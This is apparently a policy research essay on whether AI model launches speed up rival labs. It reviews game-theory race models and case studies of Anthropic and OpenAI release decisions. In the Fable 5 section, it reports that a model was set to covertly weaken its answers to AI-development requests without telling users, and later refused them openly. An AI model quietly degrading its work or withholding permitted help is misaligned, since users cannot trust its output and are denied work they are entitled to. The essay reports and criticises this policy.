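Conditions at the end of 2026 favour the objection more than those of 2022 did. With several labs close together, a lab might reasonably estimate a 95% chance of a quick rival and a delay of two months. This gives an average wait of 2.8 months and an effect on development of a little over three weeks. A model far ahead of its rivals would require different estimates, perhaps closer to those for GPT-4.

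The calculation also assumes that rivals would act the same way whatever the lab does. If several labs have equivalent models ready, each can truthfully say that its own launch changes little, even though the public would wait much longer if they all held back. If one lab's restraint made its rivals more willing to wait, cutting the chance of a quick launch from 80% to 50%, the average delay from holding back would rise from 6.8 months to 11.

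## What do game-theory models say about launches and races?

Whether rival labs would wait if one held back depends on what each expects the others to do. Economists study such choices with game theory. They list each player's options and what it would earn from every combination of choices, then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. In the models most relevant to AI, labs hurry mainly because they fear what a rival might do next. It is much less clear that a past launch makes them hurry more.

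### Launching early for fear of a rival

Preemption means acting earlier than one would like to get ahead of a rival. In the classic treatment, *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. In *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, Smirnov and Wait (2013) explain that, under this theory, one firm enters much earlier than a monopolist would and the other enters later. The early firm loses so much profit by hurrying that the two end up with equal profits.

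*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, applies the theory to AI. Two labs start work at the same time, and each lab's model improves with more work, but at a slowing rate. In Qi's example, quality after time t is 1 − e^(−t), which starts at 0 and approaches 1. The lab that releases first gets more than half of the market. A lab's profit is its model's quality times its market share, with later profits discounted.

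With a discount rate of 0.1, a lab with no rival maximizes e^(−0.1t)(1 − e^(−t)) by releasing at t = ln 11, or about 2.40, when the expression equals 0.715.

Now suppose there are two labs and the first to release gets 55% of the market. The lab that releases second has no reason to hurry, so it waits until 2.40 and earns 0.45 × 0.715 = 0.322. A lab that releases first at time t earns 0.55 × e^(−0.1t)(1 − e^(−t)). This is less than 0.322 early on, because the model is still poor, but reaches 0.322 at about 1.05. From then on each lab would rather release first and tries to do so just before the other, so the first release comes at 1.05.

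| | No rival | First lab gets 55% | First lab gets 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 2.40 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| Quality at first release | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Second release | None | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Profit of each lab | 0.715 | 0.322 | 0.286 |

The labs rush only before the first launch, because each fears the other will launch first. Once one lab has released its model, the other takes as long as it would with no rival.

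Qi's formal result has both labs releasing at the early date, which contradicts Qi's own explanation of the example, where the second lab's best response is to wait. If both labs released at 1.05 and split the market, each would earn 0.293, but either could earn 0.322 by waiting until 2.40. In this model, competition brings forward only the first release.

Qi also concludes that a compulsory wait between announcing a model and releasing it would backfire, because labs would announce sooner and ship worse models. The profit formula doesn't support this either, because an equal wait for both labs would reduce all their profits by the same proportion. They would announce at the same times as before and release later.

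In the same example, holding a model back helps if the rival is certain that the lab will not launch first, because the rival could then wait until 2.40. If the lab quietly decides to wait but the rival still fears a launch, the rival releases at 1.05 and the public gets a model just as early. A lab that promised not to go first could release immediately after its rival and still earn 0.322, leaving it no worse off than if it had raced. But it could earn 0.393 by breaking the promise and launching just before its rival, so the rival has good reason to doubt it. Fudenberg and Tirole found that both firms can sometimes hold off and adopt late without a promise, if there is little enough to gain by going first.

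### What would make the second lab hurry?

A launch can speed up the second lab only if it changes that lab's best release date. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) describes one way this could happen. In its model, a firm's profit depends on how much better its product is than its competitor's. The second firm therefore enters a fixed time after the first, long enough to offer something clearly better, so if the first firm launches six months earlier, the second does too.

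In the worked example, profit is proportional to the gap in quality, and quality improves steadily. The value of launching a time θ after the leader is then proportional to θe^(−rθ), where r is the discount rate. This value is largest when θ = 1/r, which is ten years at a discount rate of 10% a year. Real AI labs follow each other much faster, but the example shows how one launch can make another happen sooner.

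In the same model, the rush disappears if customers differ enough in how much they care about quality. The firm that enters second then earns more than the one that enters first, so no firm needs to launch early to avoid coming second, and the leader enters on the date that suits it best.

A visible lead can even discourage rivals. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that a tiny head start can keep competitors out of a race, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. Leading AI labs have often caught up with one another within months, so a small lead probably doesn't discourage them much.

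In both Qi's model and that of Dutta and colleagues, a product's quality depends only on how long its developer has waited, so the models cover early releases but not faster development, which is what the acceleration argument is mainly about. Qi also assumes that a better AI model is a safer one, which is reasonable for a chatbot that makes things up but not for an AI whose capabilities make it dangerous.

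A model of faster development would need to include labs that choose how hard to work and launches that affect that choice, for example by proving that a technique works.

### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

Labs learn how good a competitor's model is when it launches. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) examines whether such knowledge makes a race more dangerous.

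"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

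Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by 0.3. To overtake, the team behind must choose a safety level 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth s − 0.3 and losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. With enmity of 1, losing is worth nothing, so the team behind will try to overtake whenever s is above 0.3. The leader prevents this by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that knows it is far enough ahead can be perfectly careful.

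The formulas in the report give these chances of disaster for three sets of conditions:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance, where teams don't know even their own capabilities, is always safest, because a team that can't tell where it stands doesn't know whether cutting corners would change the result. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard it would be to build a powerful AI, but labs at the end of 2026 know a great deal about their own models.

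A launch today is therefore more like a change from each team knowing only its own capability to every team knowing all the teams' capabilities. That change makes the race more dangerous in the first row of the table, safer in the second, and hardly affects it in the third. The effect of a particular launch would also depend on how close it showed the race to be, since a close race is much more dangerous than a lopsided one. The game-theory model's best-known conclusion, that information increases the danger, only weakly supports keeping an AI model secret.

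### When can two firms hold each other back?

Teams in that model choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, lets two firms watch each other and change speed at any time.

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, which either stays the same or rises as the gap between capability and safety grows.

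A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm earns profits of e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is greater than β. Its own progress raises its profits more than the same amount of progress by its rival lowers them. The firms are pacing if both move at speed g and so never get ahead of safety.

Fudenberg and Koh find three regions. The last column applies their formulas to an invented example in which racing raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety advances at half its full speed.

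| Hazard | What can be an equilibrium | With the invented numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 5% a year |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 5% to 10% a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 10% a year |

Where the hazard grows with distance, the table refers to the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive.

If both firms race, each one's profits grow by 10% a year, compared with 5% if both slow down. Both therefore do better racing together as long as the hazard is below 5%. A firm that slows down alone gives up half of its own 20% growth while its rival keeps racing, so it will do this only if the hazard is above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, each firm would slow down if it expected the other to, and race otherwise.

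The choice between racing and slowing down can be very close in this middle region. In one of the paper's examples, a leading firm whose rival always races earns 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, a difference of 1.5%. A launch could matter a lot here if each firm took it as proof that the other had given up on restraint.

Greater danger makes restraint easier in this model. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes instead that even an enormous catastrophe won't deter racers if all of them would suffer it. When a developer compares deploying first with coming second, the catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels out. The conclusions differ mainly because Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will speed up regardless. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow each other down, so a firm that holds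 back may avoid the disaster.

Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it races forever, even under the strategy that would otherwise produce pacing.

### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lag before deployment hides a firm's new capabilities from its rival, which makes it more tempting to cheat by going faster than the shared pace. If the lag is a year and safety advances at half speed, the cheater is half a year of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival finds out. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't undo the lead, and the cheater earns higher profits until a disaster happens.

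In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the same invented numbers, a discount rate of 15% and a constant hazard, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about one year at a hazard of 5.5% a year, two years at 6%, and six years at 7.5%. Below 5%, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above 10% it survives any lag.

The paper assumes that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. Real labs use their unreleased models for research, which could make cheating more rewarding and secrecy more dangerous than these figures suggest.

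Knowing more about rivals can be harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model but helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's. In the first, teams learn how close the race is and then choose once, so they can use the knowledge only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In the second, firms learn whether a rival is keeping to a shared pace and can respond if it isn't, and the threat of that response discourages cheating. Labs could learn both things from the same launch. If they have no shared restraint to protect, news that the race is close may make them less careful.

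Even when firms can respond, faster news doesn't always help. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that can stop developing only once and for good, and that suspect their rival may never stop. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop:

- If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, both firms may stop at the outset, because waiting for proof would cost too much.
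- If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop. Neither does, and disaster is certain.
- If it takes less than 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow.

A small improvement in transparency could therefore do harm where a large one would do good.

### How much faster do racing labs go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, quantifies the difference between racing and coordination. In its model, three labs go through a "takeoff", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three have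 at stake.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the pace of the common rule | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| All follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
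| Race in which a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Race in which a head start matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

When one lab slows down sharply, the others cut their research from 50% to 35% of computing power. That delays them by only about two months, according to Gan's formula for arrival dates. The lab's restraint reduces risk by 27% as much as the same restraint would if it applied to every lab. Rivals hardly respond to a small amount of restraint, and they would speed up if the prize were smaller compared with what the labs already have.

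A racing lab resists delay for three reasons. Gan measures them by how much another month of waiting would have to reduce the total hazard for the lab to accept it. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the lab's counting only a third of the danger it creates for 0.5, and the chance of winning the prize for 7.5. Under the common rule, only impatience remains, because delaying every lab equally leaves each lab's chance of winning unchanged.

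Much of this comes from the assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half of their computing power for research, and adjusted the importance of a head start until the labs in the model chose to use that much. Only the 69 months are therefore a result of the model.

That result depends on two further assumptions. The first is that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so after 69 months they have about 2,900 times what they started with, and even 0.06% of that is more than they had at the start. The second is that safety knowledge keeps growing while they wait. If extra time didn't make AI safer, labs wouldn't slow down at all, whether they were racing or following the common rule. The size of the benefit also depends on the starting risk. If racing carried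 a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule would cut it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

Gan finds one other way to end the race, which is for every lab to publish all its capability findings immediately. The labs would then share a single frontier, so none could get ahead and speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each lab's research would bring the danger closer for everyone, including itself, so labs would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule.

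This is almost the reverse of the acceleration argument, since complete openness stops the race. But an ordinary launch shares very little, because customers can use the AI model while the methods behind it stay private. Gan notes that if labs delayed publishing or kept some research to themselves, part of the incentive to race would return. The game-theory model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings too.

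Gan's model could represent a launch as a change in how much labs think a head start is worth. If a hugely successful product convinced labs that a head start was worth twice as much, the takeoff would shrink from 18 months to 15. If they thought it was worth half as much, perhaps because customers kept switching to the newest model, the takeoff would lengthen to 29 months.

### What is missing for the case against a launch?

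None of these models includes a launch that speeds up rivals' AI development by teaching them something. The models by Qi and by Dutta and colleagues include launches but fix the speed of development. The models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh let firms choose their speed but not whether or when to launch, because deployment happens automatically when the takeoff ends or after a set lag. Nobody in any of the models learns from a competitor's product that an idea works, copies it, raises money because of it or enters the race.

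Theory alone therefore does little to settle whether a launch changes what rivals do. Depending on the assumptions, a launch can lead a rival to release sooner, ease off or give up. The premise has to rest on evidence of what companies actually did, such as Google's reaction to ChatGPT.

The models give much better support to part of the premise that rivals become faster or less careful. They show several ways that labs expecting to gain by being first can go faster than is good for any of them. But competition causes this, and it exists with or without a given launch. Blaming the launch would require showing that it made the prize look bigger, the race look closer or other labs look less willing to hold back.

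Most of the game-theory models have identical competitors, so if one holds back, another is always equally ready to go ahead. This setup partly builds in the answer to whether rivals would have done the same anyway. It may be a fair picture of several labs with similar AI models, but it is little help in judging a lab that is a year ahead of everyone else, whose launch could make the most difference.

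## What have companies done to avoid starting a race, and did it work?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each held something back at least once for fear of speeding up their rivals. None of these measures prevented a race, and most could have delayed one by a few months at best. A further delay to GPT-4 might have gained the most time, but OpenAI did not adopt it after asking forecasters about it.

The table estimates what each measure could have achieved alone, supposing that every other company did what it would have done anyway.

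| Measure | What it cost the company | Most it could have achieved alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude (2022) | An early lead in consumer chatbots | A few months' delay to the chatbot boom |
| Anthropic releases only models close to the public frontier (2023) | The sales that come from having the best model | One fewer company pushing the public frontier forward |
| OpenAI works on GPT-4's safety for six months before launch (2022–23) | Six months of sales | Six months' delay, partly cancelled by ChatGPT |
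| OpenAI waits six months more (not adopted) | Six more months of sales | Nearly six months' delay to the public frontier |
| Anthropic limits Fable 5's help with building AI (2026) | A tiny share of its traffic and some goodwill | Slightly slower work at labs with no comparable model |

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had a working chatbot months before ChatGPT came out. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on its strategy, the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo says training ended that summer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after Google had declared its "code red".

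Amodei told Perrigo in May 2024 that he had held Claude back to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, but "it's not totally clear-cut". He sounded surer in a February 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, saying that a race would have left Anthropic too little time to build such systems safely and that by waiting "probably the world gained a few months". Once another company had launched a chatbot, he saw no more reason to hold Claude back.

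The 2023 essay gives some support to this account. In it, Anthropic said it seldom published research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". In the same passage, it cited the decision to hold back Claude as an example of being careful about showing what frontier models could do. But the essay came out more than three months after ChatGPT, when holding back already looked far-sighted.

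Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei thinks the company gave up the lead in consumer AI. Anthropic still went on to build a very large business selling coding tools.

The delay could have gained little more than "a few months", since ChatGPT came out about three months after the summer decision that Perrigo describes. Even that assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have launched Claude straight away, and that Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did. Such excitement is far from certain for a small company with no well-known product, given how few people cared about Meta's BlenderBot that August. If both assumptions hold, and if 30% (an invented figure) of the delay passed through to AI development, the world gained about four weeks of preparation.

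Anthropic couldn't have gained much more alone, because it had no control over the other companies. Amodei recalled that "a couple of other companies" could also see how powerful the models were. Anthropic cooperated without knowing whether anyone else would. He compared the choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they both cooperated.

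Secrecy may even have sped up ChatGPT's development. A commenter in an online discussion of Anthropic's strategy suggested that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, and that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. The commenter gave this conjecture only about a 30% chance of being true and named no witness. The conjecture would fit the report that OpenAI launched ChatGPT to avoid being upstaged, but OpenAI also had Google to worry about.

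If the conjecture is true, OpenAI knew enough about Claude to fear a launch but had no way of knowing that Anthropic had decided to wait. In game-theory models of preemption, a rival in that position hurries. Another participant in the discussion replied that OpenAI might well have felt pressure from Anthropic, but that the wave of hype still came from OpenAI's own decision to release a chatbot.

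### Was the delay a costly signal?

Any company can say it puts safety first, but people have more reason to believe one that gives up money for safety, because a company that didn't care would have taken the money. Scholars of international relations call such an act a costly signal.

In October 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner that interpreted the Claude delay in this way. The paper describes four kinds of costly signal:

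- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the outset, for example by building test facilities.
- **Instalment costs:** accepting a price that falls due later.
- **Reducible costs:** paying at the outset for something that may earn the money back, such as research into models that are easier to interpret.

Delaying Claude's release seems to have cost Anthropic revenue over time rather than all at once, since the company kept losing customers to ChatGPT long after it decided to wait.

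How much we can infer about Anthropic from the delay depends on how much it expected to lose by waiting, which may have been much less than it did lose. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring "fame and fortune". But in the summer of 2022 no chatbot had yet been a great commercial success, and hardly anyone foresaw how valuable ChatGPT would be.

Anthropic also didn't announce in 2022 that it was holding back a chatbot for fear of a race, so the delay couldn't reassure OpenAI or Google that they had time to wait. The delay later impressed many people who worry about AI safety, who, according to Perrigo, took it as a sign that Anthropic would put safety before money and acclaim. It probably improved the company's reputation more than it slowed anyone down.

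The paper caused a conflict at OpenAI because Toner was on the company's board. Altman complained that it criticised OpenAI while praising Anthropic, and he tried to have Toner removed. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. The paper was only one part of a wider dispute, but Altman treated its comparison of the two labs as damaging to OpenAI, which is a reason to doubt that praising one lab's restraint will lead its competitors to copy it.

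### Releasing only when the gap is small

Anthropic also wrote in its 2023 essay that it had begun to deploy Claude because the best publicly available systems were no longer so far behind. A release that is only slightly more capable than what the public already has should do little to speed up rivals. A lab that limits itself to such releases can keep training and studying frontier models, but it leaves other labs to show the public what is newly possible.

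Anthropic wanted to train frontier models because it thought that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, and that some safety methods worked only on large ones. It wrote that it must make "every effort" to keep its safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. But it also thought that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum version of the company's essay, relayed an employee's summary of the strategy, which was to stay near the front so that the research is relevant, but not at the very front, so as not to make the race worse.

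The same commenter doubted that the first release of Claude fitted this description, since the essay seemed to imply that Claude was still ahead of anything the public could use. Anthropic had written only that the gap was smaller. GPT-4 came out the same month, so any lead was brief.

If only one lab follows the rule, the public frontier still moves about as fast as the least patient of the other labs wants. The rule makes a difference only when the lab that follows it is well ahead, as Anthropic may have been in 2022. If every leading lab followed it, nobody would go first and the public frontier would stay where it was. But each lab would have to trust that the others were waiting too, which would be hard if the rule was never made public.

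### Did Claude 3 break a promise?

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. Perrigo describes it as, by some measures, the most capable publicly available system at the time, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Critics thought Anthropic had promised not to release a model that was ahead of its competitors' models.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum discussion of Anthropic's ethics, summarises critics' claim that the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The critics say Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging that its policy had changed.

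At least two people outside Anthropic have described such an understanding. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly believed that the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. A blogger who discussed the subject with Amodei in late October 2022 came away thinking that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but give outsiders access only to second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up. The blogger thought the first two versions of Claude had matched that policy.

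Some Anthropic employees gave a different account when a critic raised the subject. They said staying behind the public frontier had never been an explicit commitment and was closer to a description of the company's priorities at the time.

Anthropic's published statements support the employees. The 2023 essay contains no promise to release only second-best models. Anthropic did plan to commit publicly to developing models above certain levels of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to letting an outside organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. A lab could keep both commitments and still release the best model in the world. The critics' evidence all comes from private conversations, where a listener can easily mistake a plan for a promise.

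Still, the investor, the blogger and the employee quoted on the forum all described much the same strategy, so it is unlikely that they all misheard, though they may have influenced one another. Anthropic most likely went against an impression that its leaders had helped to create, rather than a public promise. It had a fair reason to change its plans after ChatGPT came out, but less excuse for not telling the people who had invested in the company, joined it or defended it because of the earlier plans.

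Holding Claude 3 back would probably have done little to slow the race. Claude 3 Opus was hardly better than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, so its release barely moved the public frontier. The greater loss was to trust, because rivals deciding whether to wait can't rely on a lab's promise to hold back if it's unclear whether the lab made one.

By 2026 Anthropic was no longer trying to stay behind. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a strategy of "successfully staying on the frontier of AI development", and the company gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally at about the same time. It still keeps some models private, and in August it said it had no plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was not slowing development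 broadly, so the decision is weak evidence that it was trying to slow the race.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

Before it launched GPT-4, OpenAI tried to predict how the launch would affect acceleration risk. It recruited forecasters for their track records in forecasting competitions rather than their knowledge of AI. They estimated how concrete indicators of acceleration would change if OpenAI altered aspects of the launch such as its timing, its publicity and the way the company sold the model.

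The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI did not publish the size of the predicted effects, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecasters expected the six-month delay to slow rivals by five months or by one week. OpenAI called its approach to such forecasts experimental.

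OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements to GPT-4 before releasing it, and said acceleration risk was one of the reasons it took that time. It launched the model in March 2023, without waiting another six months, and offered it to ChatGPT's paying subscribers.

Holding back GPT-4 for the first six months probably did less to restrain rivals than it could have, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that time and Google declared its emergency in response. Holding back a company's best model does little to avoid alarming competitors if the company releases a weaker one that alarms them just as much.

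The further delay might have achieved more. Waiting achieves little when a rival has an equivalent model ready, but nobody released a better model than GPT-4 for almost a year. OpenAI alone could have kept the public frontier lower for nearly the whole six months. If 30% of that time had carried over to AI development, the delay would have slowed it by almost two months. The true figure could be lower, because Google was already hurrying and investors were already spending in response to ChatGPT.

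Launching with little publicity looks less promising. OpenAI wrote that, judging from recent launches, this approach can have limited effect, especially when a model gives people new abilities that are easy to use. It didn't name the launches, but the description fits ChatGPT, which spread mainly because users showed one another what it could do, and a company can't prevent that by advertising less.

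OpenAI also studied how GPT-4 might affect international stability. It concluded that the model would probably affect other countries mainly by increasing demand there for competing products. Government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, and the transfer of practical know-how between scientists could also add to the acceleration. An American lab would have little effect on most of these factors by changing a launch date.

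OpenAI's charter promises that if another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This could do far more to slow a race than a delayed launch, because it would remove a leading competitor. But OpenAI decides whether the other project qualifies, and a company that is losing a race has a strong incentive to decide that the leader doesn't share its values.

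### The limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its head of product management said the model scored 10 to 20 points higher than the company's previous model or other frontier models. Anthropic was not trying to stay behind the public frontier, but it did try to restrict rivals' use of the model to build their own, which was one way the launch could speed them up.

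In the system card, Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development overall, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. It was particularly concerned about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems that pose similar risks", possibly without comparable safeguards. It took the wording from its February risk report, which also lists copying and extra investment in AI among the ways its models might help competitors.

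Anthropic also acknowledged in the risk report that faster development might reduce some risks, for example by keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states. It did not claim to know whether acceleration was harmful on balance, so the limits on Fable 5 were a precaution against a danger it considered uncertain.

The limits applied to work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. At first they were hidden from users. According to the original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic might weaken the model's answers by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or slightly retraining it. Fable 5 handled dangerous requests about cybersecurity or biology openly, by switching the user to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

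Anthropic expected the limits to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, but the reaction was fierce. The critics had several different complaints:

- **Deception.** Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and writes Interconnects, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is itself misaligned.
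- **Self-interest.** Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy gave support to people who say that labs use safety to justify monopolies.
- **Unequal access.** Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated.
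- **Harm to research.** Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports worries that the limits would stop academics from testing the model or doing AI research in the public interest.

Late the next day, Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and made the limits visible. Its apps now pass such requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason and can choose to have Opus answer instead.

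The change addressed the complaint about deception but not the others. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed it but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. The change may also have made the limits easier to evade, because an engineer who sees a refusal can reword the request or use another company's model, rather than perhaps wasting days on an answer they don't know is deliberately poor.

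A rival that accepts help from the older model, Opus 4.8, still gets some of the benefit. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the extra safeguards, achieved an average speedup of about 70 times, and Opus 4.8 achieved about 33 times. Part of the difference arose because Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of improvements. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, reached about 51 times.

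The limits therefore probably slowed some work at smaller labs that had no comparable model, though OpenAI and Google could use their own. The limits did nothing about the other effects of the launch, since every competitor could still see what Fable 5 could do and lose customers to it. Any slowdown would also be hard to detect, because US export controls took Fable 5 off the market within days for an unrelated security reason. It came back on 1 July with a new safeguard. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the safeguard blocks the technique behind the security concern more than 99% of the time.

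Howard's objection is the hardest for Anthropic to answer, because the limits slow others without slowing Anthropic. Anthropic would presumably reply that it is more careful than the labs it is holding back. In an essay discussed in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the company said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but that it would not pause alone, because the least cautious developers could then catch up. This may persuade people who trust Anthropic more than they trust its competitors, but it is unlikely to persuade the competitors themselves, and the limits may have given some of them a new reason to race. Lambert wrote that Anthropic's actions had "galvanized" his peers who build open models, who wanted AI they could trust, modify and control themselves.

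## Is releasing the model safer than keeping it back?

A lab that holds a model back usually keeps using it, so its employees learn what the model can do while everyone else prepares for weaker models. Some people think this gap in knowledge is more dangerous than any racing a release might cause. Others defend releases because they want careful labs to stay ahead, or because they don't believe the labs' warnings.

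### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI's main argument for releasing models rests on what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger models and using its experience with each to make the next one safer. Its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives the public, lawmakers and institutions time to understand AI, adapt to it and write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI also wanted to avoid situations in which the world has only one chance to get something right.

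The case for releasing models depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. It now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last, so lessons from one should help with the next. On this view, it says, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

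OpenAI has applied the policy even to a model it considers dangerous. In August 2026, Altman said that restricting powerful models to a few users was not the right strategy, but that the company's next model, Astra, needed a little more time because of its hacking skills, according to a Chinese news report, 界面's *奥特曼称OpenAI正推进Astra开放，但因网络安全风险需延后部署* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, gave the model the company's first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By 3 September OpenAI had begun a phased release, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). In a post quoted in Reece's *Astra* (2026), Altman argued that people have to see where AI is heading and how models behave outside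 the lab.

Public attention can correct mistakes. Anthropic made its hidden limits on Fable 5 visible the day after launch because so many developers objected. If only a few dozen hand-picked partners had had access, they would probably have complained more quietly.

But as Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* points out, the argument for gradual release doesn't support doing research at full speed. People adapt in the time between models. A lab could gradually release six improvements over one year, which gives people two months to adjust to each, or over three years, which gives them six months. If each launch also makes rivals hurry, the gaps shrink and gradual release loses some of its benefit.

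Some kinds of adaptation are slow no matter how much warning people get. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, after which defenders' main difficulty was fixing them fast enough. Releasing a model even better at finding flaws would have added to the backlog of unfixed ones, unless it could also write and test the fixes.

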